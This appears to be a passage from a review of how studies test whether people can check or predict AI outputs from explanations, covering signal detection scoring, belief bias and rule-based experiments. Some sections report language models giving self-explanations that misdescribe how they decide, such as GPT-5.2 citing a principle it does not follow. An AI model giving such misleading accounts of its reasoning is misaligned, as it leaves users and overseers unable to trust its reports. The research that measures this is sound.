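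Verification is easier than simulation when the rationale sets conditions on the output without naming it. Suppose a model recommends a tent because the customer wants one that is light and waterproof. To verify the recommendation, a salesperson looks up the tent's weight and whether it is waterproof. To simulate it, the salesperson has to search the catalogue for a tent that meets both conditions. Each extra preference adds one look-up to the check but can make the search much longer. The salesperson can also stop checking at the first condition that fails. If several tents qualify, it may be impossible to score the simulation against the model, because the rationale doesn't show which one the model picked.

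### Changing the input

Tasks called "counterfactual" differ considerably in difficulty. Narayanan and colleagues define the task as finding a change to the input that would alter the output. Lage and colleagues supplied the change and asked whether it would affect the alien's satisfaction with the recommended meal.

Lage and colleagues' counterfactual task amounts to two verifications, one before an input changes and one after. Suppose a sad alien wants spices, a calm alien wants spices or dairy, and the alien's mood changes from sad to calm. If the system recommends milk, the meal goes from unacceptable to acceptable, so the answer is "yes". If the system recommends spices, the meal is acceptable both times, so the answer is "no". A participant who notices only that a different rule applies after the change will get the second case wrong.

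Doing two checks also gives people more chances to make a mistake. If someone gets each check right with probability *p*, and errors on the two are independent, the probability of a correct final answer is

> *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

where the second term covers the cases in which two errors cancel out. A person who is right 90 percent of the time on single checks would be right 82 percent of the time on this task.

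Hase and Bansal also supplied the change but asked people to predict the model's new output. They considered this easier to run at scale than asking people to invent changes. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked people to make the change themselves. Their 340 participants saw data about wines or mushrooms, with explanations given as rules, numerical weights or both. In the counterfactual task, participants had to alter one attribute as little as possible to flip the AI's prediction.

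Participants did worse on the counterfactual task than on forward simulation, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute to the need to reason backwards. When the explanation gives weights, a person simulating a prediction multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds up the results. To flip the prediction, the person has to start from the total and work out how far an attribute must change. If the total is 1.5 above the threshold and an attribute has a weight of 0.5, that attribute has to fall by more than 3.

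Different tasks can also call for different explanations. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) generated explanations with particular properties, tried them on simulated users and then tested the results with people. Faithfulness mattered for forward simulation, while robustness (roughly, similar inputs getting similar explanations) mattered for counterfactual simulation. A consistency check rewards neither property, because it covers a single case and doesn't depend on how the model works.

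### The two senses of justification

In a justification task, the user writes reasons for a prediction or rates the reasons shown on the screen. But "justification" can also mean a system's argument that its own output is reasonable. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) use this second sense in *Generating Visual Explanations* and contrast it with introspection. An introspection explanation describes how the model reached its output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification explanation describes how the visible evidence fits the output, for example by pointing out that the bird has red eyes. Hendricks and colleagues chose to generate justifications because people can use them without knowing how computer vision works.

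One system classifies a photograph of a bird, then passes the image and the predicted species to a component that generates the explanation. Because this component is given the prediction, it justifies whatever species the classifier chose, and the features it mentions may not be the ones that determined the prediction.

Training encourages the model to write sentences that describe the bird in the photograph and distinguish its species from others. For the second aim, the reward is *p*(*C* | *w*), the probability that a separate classifier assigns to the true species *C* given only the sentence *w*. This is much like forward simulation by a machine that has the rationale but not the input. But on human-written descriptions it had not seen before, the classifier picked the right species out of 200 only 22 percent of the time, possibly because many accurate descriptions fit several species.

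A follow-up, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), lets the system point to the relevant parts of the image, which should make its claims easier to check against the image. The paper also argues that researchers need justifications written by people to evaluate those the system generates. By that standard, a system does well if it defends an answer as a person would, however it reached the answer. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, warns that justification can focus on persuasion.

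In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) use a "justifying" task that fits neither sense neatly. People see only the text fragments that an explanation method picked out as evidence, and guess the class of the whole document. The method gains 1 point if they confidently guess the class the model predicted and 0.5 if they guess it without confidence, and loses the same amounts for other guesses. It still gains points if the model was wrong and the fragments lead people to the same wrong class. Like the reward for bird descriptions, this is forward simulation without the input. In a separate task, people guess the true class of a document when the model is unsure. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also cite Biran and McKeown (2017) for the idea that explanations help people "verify" a less capable AI's decisions, which sounds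 like a correctness check.

A rationale can be convincing and still fail verification. Suppose a shop recommends a three-kilogram tent, explaining that extra weight is tiring on a long walk, so this customer should carry less than two kilograms. The reasons are sensible and relevant, and a reader might rate them highly, but they count against the tent. Verification requires comparing the reasons with the prediction, while a reader can rate the reasons without making that comparison. Conversely, the answer follows from the argument for Sydney, but anyone who knows Australia will find that argument unconvincing.

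Ratings also seem to be a poor guide to whether explanations help people predict a model. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For text, an increase from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in predictive accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, a range that includes zero but allows a modest benefit. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible people considered an explanation and how accurately it let them infer the model's other answers. Both results concern simulation, so they are only indirect evidence about verification.

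### Hase and Bansal's before-and-after tests

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers need to know how well people predict the model without it. Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four stages:

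1. The student studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and the true labels.
2. The student predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the examples.
3. The student studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The student predicted the model's output for the same cases as in stage 2.

The students never saw explanations of the cases they had to predict, because many explanations reveal the answer. For example, LIME, a method that approximates the model around one input with a weighted sum, shows the predicted output along with the weights. Hase and Bansal point out that three earlier studies used the same cases for explanation and prediction.

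This precaution makes the task harder than the forward simulation in the table above. The students had to learn how the model behaved from explanations of other cases and then remember it, which some said was difficult. The counterfactual test relied less on memory. Students saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

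People can also do well on a simulation test by ignoring the model and working out the true label, since a good model is usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced the cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods and found only two clear improvements. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71 percent. A method that shows the most similar typical example raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from about 63 percent. The margins of error, about 9 points either way, were nearly as large as the effects. Hase and Bansal made 20 estimates from overlapping data, and we would expect about one to fall below the usual 5 percent threshold by chance alone. The study is stronger evidence that many explanations don't help much than that these two do.

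### Predicting a language model's other answers

Chen and colleagues adapted the counterfactual test to explanations that language models write about their own answers. For each new question, a reader uses the explanation to infer what the model will answer, or marks the question ⊥ ("cannot infer"). If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. An explanation's *precision* is the share of new questions, excluding those marked ⊥, on which the model's answer matches the reader's inference.

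Precision was about 80 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions. In one failure, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because a BLT contains bacon and Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said it was not hard to find. The first answer passes a consistency check, so the problem appears only when someone asks another question.

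Chen and colleagues also made a model explain the answer it had not chosen. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so it had to argue for a wrong answer. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. A verification task might well fail to detect this difference, since a rationale can be consistent with a wrong answer.

The user study in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found that GPT-4's explanations only slightly improved people's predictions of its answers. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up. They were right 61.4 percent of the time without the explanation and 63.4 percent with it. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. Persuasive details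 irrelevant to that question sometimes made predictions worse, and led a few participants to abandon a correct prediction.

Most of the larger studies use language models as the readers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly drawn from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and employee turnover. Five models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the answer to the second case in each pair, with and without the explanation of the first. The researchers then calculated the *normalised simulatability gain*:

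> (*A*with − *A*without) / (1 − *A*without)

where *A* is the accuracy of the predictions. If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or about 33 percent, which means that the explanations removed a third of the errors. The 18 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had gains of 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Before normalisation, this was an improvement of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

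Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that its principle is not to take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A person verifying the first decision would be right to accept it, because continuing straight follows from the principle. Only the second case shows that the principle doesn't describe how the model decides.

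An explanation can also help a reader predict a model's answer just by helping the reader answer the question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested for this with three small open models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning on the original question raised the share of exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for a short explanation written after the answer. But Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama's own answers and 18.2 on average when it was predicting the other two models' answers, so about three-quarters of the benefit came from information about the passage or the task, and the rest was specific to Llama. Mayne and colleagues also found a model-specific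 benefit, since models' own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer.

These gains may not carry over to people. In the study with 28 volunteers, a language model doing the same task agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60 percent of the time. Language models also generally gained much more from the explanations than the volunteers did.

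Treating *f*(*x′*) as a single correct answer is also a problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can answer the same input differently on different runs, and argues that one run is not definitive evidence about faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues recorded one output per input, so some apparent contradictions between an explanation and a later answer could be random variation. Verification avoids this problem because it checks a prediction the model has already made.

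### Rationales that say too much or too little

The tasks differ most clearly in two extreme cases: when the entire rationale is "The answer is B," and when the rationale permits every answer, as with a rule that an alien will eat anything.

| Task | "The answer is B" | Every answer permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Accept B and reject anything else | Accept everything |
| Forward simulation, scored against the rationale | B | Any response is correct |
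| Forward simulation, scored against the model | B, if the rationale reports the model's answer accurately | A guess |
| Counterfactual: does the verdict change? | Cannot infer | Always "no" |
| Counterfactual: what is the new output? | Cannot infer | A guess |

If a rationale states the answer, participants can verify the prediction just by matching letters. When the experimenter has changed the displayed prediction from B to C, for example, they can spot the mismatch without following any reasoning. Hase and Bansal's concern about giving away the label therefore applies to verification too, even though the prediction is already on the screen. To test whether people can follow the reasoning, the experimenter has to remove the answer from the rationale. If the answer is left in, the experimenter can detect a rationale that contains no reasoning only by asking about a new input.

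When a rationale permits every answer, the right verdict depends on what "consistent" means. The alien that eats anything will be satisfied with carrots, so a participant should accept them. But in an example from Hendricks and colleagues, an image-captioning system might describe a western grebe as a large bird in the water with a white neck and a black back, which also fits a Laysan albatross. The description permits "western grebe" but doesn't give enough support for it, because the bird belongs to only one species, while several meals could satisfy the alien. For classifications and factual questions, a checker who wants the rationale to support the prediction should therefore ask whether it rules out the alternatives.

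## Designing and scoring a verification study

The obvious way to score a yes-or-no task is to count the correct verdicts, but the total depends on the mix of items as well as on how well people check them. Suppose a checker accepts 90 percent of consistent items and 50 percent of inconsistent ones. If half of the items are consistent, the checker is right 70 percent of the time. If 90 percent are consistent, the same checker is right 86 percent of the time, because

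> 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

The checker hasn't improved and still accepts half of the inconsistent items. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would score 90 percent.

The mix also affects how reliable a single verdict is. Out of 100 items in the balanced set, this checker accepts 70, of which 45 (64 percent) are consistent. Out of 100 in the other set, it accepts 86, of which 81 (94 percent) are consistent, but 90 percent of the set was consistent to begin with. It rejects the other 14 items, nine of them wrongly.

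### Sensitivity and response bias

How often people accept items depends on how well they can tell good ones from bad and how willing they are to accept when unsure. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the proportion of correct responses in a yes-or-no task depends on both.

In the theory, each item gives the checker an impression of how well the prediction fits. Consistent items make a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The checker accepts an item if the impression is above some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

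> *d′* = *z*(correct acceptance rate) − *z*(wrong acceptance rate)

The *criterion*, *c*, measures response bias. It is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between the two averages:

> *c* = −½ [*z*(correct acceptance rate) + *z*(wrong acceptance rate)]

The function *z* takes a proportion and gives the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of the mean, so *z*(0.5) is 0. Ninety percent lies to the left of a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so *z*(0.9) is 1.28, and by symmetry *z*(0.1) is −1.28.

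For the checker above, *d′* is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28, and *c* is −½(1.28 + 0) = −0.64. A *d′* of 0 would mean the checker couldn't tell the items apart. The negative *c* means the checker leans towards accepting. The next table compares this lenient checker with two others who have the same sensitivity but different thresholds.

| Checker | Accepts consistent items | Accepts inconsistent items | *d′* | *c* | Accuracy, 50% consistent | Accuracy, 90% consistent |
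|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 70% | 86% |
| Neutral | 74% | 26% | 1.28 | 0 | 74% | 74% |
| Strict | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 | 70% | 54% |

On the set with few inconsistent items, the lenient checker appears far better than the strict one, although they are equally good at telling consistent items from inconsistent ones. On the balanced set they get the same score, even though the lenient one wrongly accepts five times as many items.

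The distinction between sensitivity and bias matters when someone wants to improve the checking. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The cause is usually a change in bias, so remedies aimed at sensitivity would fail. A shop whose staff accept too many bad recommendations would likewise need to know whether the staff can't spot the errors or are too ready to accept recommendations.

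Recent studies of AI assistance use the same measures for correctness checks. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports *d′* and *c* for 290 people who judged whether a theme was present, with different kinds of AI help or none. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting incorrect advice is a false alarm. Only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI count, which is sensible because a person who already agrees has nothing to accept.

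Researchers also differ over which response counts as a "yes". If a study treats an inconsistent item as the signal and a rejection as the "yes", *d′* stays the same but *c* changes sign. Some researchers leave the minus sign out of the formula for *c*, which also reverses its sign. Reporting the acceptance rates for consistent and inconsistent items avoids the confusion and lets readers calculate accuracy for any mix of the two.

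*d′* is independent of bias only if both sets of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread, and yes-or-no answers can't show whether they do. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend graded responses, such as confidence ratings, to test whether the spreads are equal. Some researchers prefer *A′*, a measure that doesn't assume bell curves but is also controversial. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes *A′* for explanations in recommender systems.

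Short tests can produce rates of 0 or 100 percent, for which *z* is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each number of items. In a ten-question test with five items of each kind, a person with a perfect score then has rates of 5.5/6 and 0.5/6, and a *d′* of 2.77. Nobody can score higher, so the test can't distinguish a good checker from an excellent one.

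An experimenter can avoid response bias by showing two predictions for the same input and rationale and asking which one is consistent. The proportion of correct choices then measures sensitivity, as long as people don't favor one position on the screen. Someone with a *d′* of 1.28 should be right about 82 percent of the time. But a salesperson checking one recommended tent has to decide whether it is good enough, and a comparison doesn't test that.

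### Making inconsistent items

An experimenter can make a consistent item inconsistent by changing the prediction, the rationale or the input. Suppose a customer wants a tent under two kilograms for a walking trip, or one that sleeps four for a car trip. The customer is going on foot, and the system recommends a two-person tent weighing 1.8 kilograms. This item is consistent, and any of the following changes would make it inconsistent.

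| Part changed | New version | How a checker catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The recommended tent weighs three kilograms | By comparing the tent with the preference |
| Rationale | The weight limit for walking trips is one and a half kilograms | By reading the preference closely |
| Input | The customer is going by car | By working out which preference applies |

Changing the input reveals which participants compare the prediction only with the rationale. They see that the prediction is a light tent and the rationale states a preference for light tents, so they accept the prediction. Changing the prediction to the three-kilogram tent doesn't reveal them, because they correctly reject it for conflicting with the rationale. If every inconsistent item in a study has a changed prediction, participants can do well without reading the input.

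When the rationale is written in prose, changing the input or the rationale may also make the rationale ungrounded. If the text says "because you are walking" and the customer is now driving, the text misdescribes the case even though the light tent still follows from it. Ye and Durrett's governor example also had a rationale that was ungrounded but consistent with the prediction. The experimenter has to decide in advance whether such an item counts as inconsistent, and tell participants.

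An experimenter who plants errors knows the right verdict, but planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own. Natural errors are realistic but can be scarce. At the rates Ovalle and colleagues found in English reasoning traces, collecting 20 natural mismatches would take about 650 to 2,200 traces, depending on the model, and someone would have to confirm each mismatch.

A compromise is to plant errors that a real system might make. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues did this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), using a simulated AI that judged the fat content of meals from photographs. In one case it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon. Every participant saw errors at the same points in the sequence, but the foods varied, so an unusually obvious mistake couldn't always fall in the same place.

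Narayanan and colleagues made half of their items inconsistent so that participants couldn't learn to give the same answer every time. An even split also provides the most information about both acceptance rates for a given number of items. But participants who notice that half of the recommendations are bad have good reason to be more suspicious than a salesperson whose system is nearly always right. The sensitivity measured in a balanced study is therefore more likely than the criterion to apply in the shop.

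### Belief bias

People tend to accept an argument when they find its conclusion believable, which is called *belief bias*. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 students short passages and asked them to assume that everything in each passage was true and judge whether a conclusion followed. This task is close to a consistency check, where the passage stands for the input and rationale and the conclusion stands for the prediction.

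One passage stated that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because both statements would be true if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. But the conclusion is true, so it is tempting to accept it. The same two statements do entail that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is much harder to believe. The students accepted the following shares of conclusions:

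| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 92% | 46% |
| Conclusion doesn't follow | 92% | 8% |

Participants accepted believable conclusions at the same rate whether or not they followed. Stricter instructions didn't remove the bias. In a third experiment, Evans and colleagues told 32 students to say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the information given. Of the conclusions that didn't follow, the students still accepted 67 percent of the believable ones, compared with 6 percent of the unbelievable ones.

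The difference between two acceptance rates depends on the threshold as well as on *d′*. The neutral and lenient checkers in the earlier table have the same *d′*, but the difference is 48 points for the neutral checker and 40 for the lenient one. Yet for decades, psychologists took results like those of the first experiment to mean that belief affects how well people reason. In that experiment, the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments differed by 38 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable and did not differ when it was believable.

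Dube, Rotello and Heit made this criticism in 2010. They collected confidence ratings, which show how correct and wrong acceptances rise together as the threshold falls. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) report in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* that believable and unbelievable arguments in that study lay at different points on much the same curve. People were equally good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, but more willing to accept the believable ones.

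Klauer and Kellen replied that believable conclusions might instead produce the same curves by making both valid and invalid arguments seem stronger, without changing the threshold. Stephens and colleagues tested this by giving one group of about 40 students only believable conclusions and another only unbelievable ones. If belief only made arguments seem stronger, each group should have set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and the two groups should have had similar acceptance rates. Instead, the bias was as large as when a single group saw both kinds. They concluded that it is a response bias, and argued the same in *Belief bias is response bias* (2019).

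Belief probably does affect accuracy in some cases. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found no general effect of belief on sensitivity, but found that the effect depends on individual differences. *The neural correlates of belief bias* summarises an earlier study by Trippas and others, in which belief also affected accuracy among people of higher cognitive ability, with complex arguments and no time limit. Verification studies are likely to meet some of these conditions, since rationales can be complex and participants often have no time limit.

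Participants' beliefs can invalidate a consistency check on a familiar topic, because in most natural collections of model answers, the consistent ones are more often true. Suppose 90 percent of the consistent answers are true, but only 20 percent of the inconsistent ones. A participant who knows the subject and accepts exactly the true answers will have a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2.12 without reading a single rationale. High sensitivity therefore shows that the participant can separate consistent answers from inconsistent ones, but not how they do it.

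The experimenter can vary truth and consistency independently by including items like "Sydney" (consistent but false) and "Canberra" (true but inconsistent). If the study has equal numbers of all four combinations, a participant who relies only on knowledge will have a *d′* of 0. Calculating *d′* separately for true and false predictions would also show whether belief affects sensitivity or only the criterion.

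Belief also affects response time. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that people took longer and made more mistakes when a conclusion's believability conflicted with its validity. If a study uses response time to measure how hard a rationale is to follow, slow responses could therefore reflect surprise at the answer rather than difficulty with the rules.

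Invented subjects, such as the aliens in the rule-based experiments, avoid the problem because participants have no prior beliefs about them. But participants then have to look up facts that they would know in real life, and the experiment can't measure how well they set aside what they already know. The results may therefore not apply to doctors, who know a great deal about patients. That knowledge might lead them to miss a flaw in the argument for a familiar diagnosis, or help them notice an omission that they couldn't find from a set of supplied rules.

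A study can also use invented words in only part of an argument. Stephens and colleagues put a nonsense word in the premises, as in "No beers are krabbers", so that students could have opinions about the conclusion but hardly any about the premises. They also rotated the subject matter between valid and invalid arguments, so that an easy topic couldn't favor either kind.

### Controls, incentives and exclusions

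In a correctness check, a condition without the rationale shows how well people do with only the prediction and their own knowledge, so any improvement when the rationale is added is its benefit. A consistency check should be impossible without the rationale, so if people in this condition still get more than half of a balanced set right, the items contain clues, such as odd wording in the altered ones.

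In pilot studies, Narayanan and colleagues found that time limits or requests for quick answers made participants much less accurate, because people guessed as time ran out rather than miss the question. In the main experiments, they made accuracy the primary goal and speed the secondary one. Harder rationales then mostly led to slower answers rather than more errors, which suits a study of response time but leaves little variation in accuracy to analyse.

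Pay affects the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov note that jurors need less evidence to convict when the penalty is light, and participants may similarly adjust to the penalty for a mistake. If 90 percent of items are consistent, paying a fixed amount for each correct verdict rewards participants for accepting nearly everything. A checker with a *d′* of 1.28 would earn the most with a criterion of about −1.71, accepting 99 percent of the consistent items and 86 percent of the inconsistent ones. Paying nine times as much for catching an inconsistent item as for accepting a consistent one would make a neutral criterion the most profitable.

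Practice questions help people understand the task, but using them to exclude participants changes who the results describe. Narayanan and colleagues kept only participants who answered all three initial practice questions correctly, or both of two additional ones. This removed many people rushing through for the money, but left only 452 of the 600 recruits. As the researchers acknowledge, it may also have raised accuracy artificially, because everyone who remained could already do the task reasonably well. Some of those excluded may have tried hard and still failed to follow the rules, and a study of interpretability should record those failures.

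Buçinca and colleagues instead excluded people who failed common-sense questions, such as what colour the sky is. This removed 17 of 200 participants in one experiment and 11 of 113 in another. Questions like these exclude fewer people and don't select for the skill under study, but they miss people who pay just enough attention to pass.

### Proxy tasks and real decisions

Even a carefully designed verification study makes people read the rationale, which they could ignore at work. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether this kind of difference matters, using forward simulation as the artificial, or *proxy*, task. They paid 183 people $2 each to predict a simulated AI's answers about whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on a plate. Participants already knew the true fat content, so they only had to work out what the AI would say. In a second experiment, people were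 paid $5 to make the judgment about fat themselves and could use the AI's recommendation if they wished.

Both experiments compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant answered 24 questions, and those who saw explanations got 12 with each kind. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the time. Of the 102 people in the second experiment, 65 saw explanations, 19 saw only recommendations and 18 had no AI.

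| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted more, proxy task | 58% | 42% |
| Trusted more, real decision | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred, proxy task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred, real decision | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy, proxy task | 64% | 64% |
| Accuracy, real decision, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy, real decision, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the real decisions, most people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although these made them worse at noticing the AI's errors. The ratings were a poor guide to performance, and the proxy task did not reveal the difference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

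Overall accuracy in the real decisions didn't differ significantly between the explanations, because the AI was usually right. Signal detection measures show the difference more clearly. Since each question had only two answers, the figures for correct and incorrect recommendations convert directly into acceptance rates. These averages give a *d′* of about 1.1 with similar meals and 0.8 with ingredients, and a *c* of about −0.2 and −0.5 respectively. With ingredient lists, participants had slightly lower sensitivity and leaned more towards accepting the recommendations.

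Participants' average scores were also no higher than the roughly 75 percent they would have gotten by always following the AI. They got 46 percent right without the AI, 68 percent with recommendations alone and 74 percent with explanations.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people find ingredient lists more demanding and avoid the effort when they can. In the proxy task they had to study the explanations, so they preferred the easier kind. In the real task they could skip the explanation and follow the recommendation. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't include verification, which resembles the proxy task in making people engage with the rationale. The evidence on errors is limited because each participant saw only about three errors with each kind of explanation. The two experiments also differed in pay and in the information on the screen, so the task may not account for the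 whole reversal.

Tasks that people can't do without the explanation are still useful. Nofshin and colleagues chose such tasks to isolate the effect of an explanation's properties. If people ignore a rationale in a real decision, the result doesn't show whether they could have followed it. To test both whether people can follow a rationale and whether they use it, an experimenter can give the same items to two groups, asking one whether the prediction follows from the rationale and letting the other decide how much of the rationale to read.

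Asking people to explain their verdicts may change how they use the explanations. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 more participants think aloud while making the real decisions, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them.

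## Experiments with rule-based explanations

The alien experiments are still the main evidence on the consistency check itself. Participants had to rely on the explanation, whereas people making real decisions in the food photograph study by Buçinca and colleagues could ignore it. The alien experiments therefore address which features of a rationale slow down people who are reading it, which features cause mistakes, and whether checking a prediction is easier than producing one.

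### How the experiments worked

Narayanan and colleagues ran six experiments in 2018, testing three features of the rules in two settings. They recruited 100 people for each experiment. After the practice questions 452 of the 600 remained, between 70 and 88 per experiment, and each answered 10 or 12 questions, half of them with consistent recommendations. The researchers varied:

- Length. The decision set had 2, 6 or 10 lines, and the output side of a rule had up to 2 or up to 5 terms, such as "fruit" or "grains".
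- New concepts. Each decision set contained between one and five cognitive chunks. Some were explicit, with a name and a line of their own. Others were implicit, so that the conditions appeared in full wherever a rule needed them.
- Repetition. The conditions in the input appeared between one and five times in the rules.

The rule about windy weekends uses an explicit chunk because "windy" is defined on its own line. An implicit version would have a single line that gives fruit and grains when the alien is checking the news or coughing on a weekend.

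The medical version kept the logic of each question but replaced the weather with symptoms and the food with drugs. The researchers wanted to know whether an unfamiliar subject with higher stakes would change the results. They chose names that made the drugs easy to sort by type. For example, Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin were all antibiotics.

Lage and colleagues repeated the six experiments between July and December 2018, recruiting 150 people for each. They analysed data from 367 of the 900 recruits, with 52 to 70 per experiment. The levels changed slightly, to 2, 5 or 10 lines; 1, 3 or 5 new concepts; and 2 to 5 repetitions. The main addition was that each decision set appeared three times, in a verification, a simulation and a counterfactual question, with the words shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise it.

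Both groups analysed response times only for correct answers, and subtracted each participant's average so that slow readers didn't distort the comparison. They then used linear regression to estimate how many seconds each feature added.

### Length, new concepts and repetition

The table gives the estimates in seconds. The 2019 figures combine all three kinds of question. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

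| Change to the rules | Recipes, 2018 | Medicine, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicine, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8* | +3.3* | +1.0 | +1.2* |
| One more output term | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4* |
| One more new concept | +8.4* | +4.6* | +5.9* | +6.0* |
| One more repetition | +2.4* | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Concepts left unnamed | −15.3* | −11.8* | −7.9* | −13.0* |

Every added complication slowed people down, in both settings and both years. New concepts added the most time per unit. Lage and colleagues rank them first and length second, with repetition well behind in third.

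The ranking is less certain than it appears, because a line and a concept are not comparable units. Participants needed every concept to reach the verdict, but they could skim a line that didn't apply to the case. The 2018 results also don't consistently support the ranking over the full range tested. In the medical version, going from 2 lines to 10 added about 26 seconds, and going from one concept to five added about 18. In the recipe version, the increases were close, at about 30 and 34 seconds. New concepts clearly added more time than lines only in 2019, when they added about 24 seconds across the range in both settings, compared with 8 or 9 for lines.

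It isn't clear why each added line increased response time three times as much in 2018 as in 2019. One possible reason is that Lage and colleagues had each observation about the alien appear exactly three times in the 2019 experiments, however long the decision set was. Participants looking for "rainy" could then skip most of the added lines.

The text and the results table of the 2019 study disagree about where length mattered. In both the conference paper and the longer technical report, Lage and colleagues write that the number of lines and of output terms significantly affected response time only in the recipe version. In the table, the effects are significant only in the medical version. The table is right, because its recipe column matches the figures (1.01 seconds per line, with a p-value of 0.003) in Lage and colleagues' shorter 2018 paper, which covers only the recipe experiments.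 The two settings are also reversed in the text's description of the one experiment in which counterfactual questions were not significantly slower than simulation. These errors do not affect the broader conclusion, since the estimates for the two settings are similar.

### Why naming a concept made things slower

Participants took 8 to 15 seconds longer when the concepts had names. The researchers had expected names to help. Naming a concept splits a long condition into a definition and a short rule, as a good writer or programmer would, and people remember more when they can group items into meaningful units.

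Some of the delay comes from the extra line needed to define each named concept. Narayanan and colleagues judged that the effect was larger than these lines alone would produce, but their 2018 estimates suggest that the lines could account for most of it. The decision sets had three concepts on average, and at the 2018 rates three more lines would take about 11 seconds for recipes and 10 for medicine, compared with observed delays of 15.3 and 11.8 seconds. At the 2019 rates, three lines would take only 3 or 4 seconds, compared with observed delays of 7.9 and 13.0, so something else was probably slowing people down as well.

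Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions make a decision set harder to scan, or that people prefer to work out an answer within one long line rather than carry a result between lines. They also propose testing whether concepts that are familiar, or that recur more often, would give a different result.

Familiarity with a concept seems especially likely to matter. Every question concerned a different alien, so participants had to learn each concept from scratch and then discard it, whereas a doctor who uses the term "high-risk patient" every day doesn't have to look it up. In the 2019 experiments, a named concept appeared only twice after its definition, so the name could save little reading. Some names were also misleading, such as "windy" for an alien who coughs. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ute Schmid and others in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made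 simulation faster.

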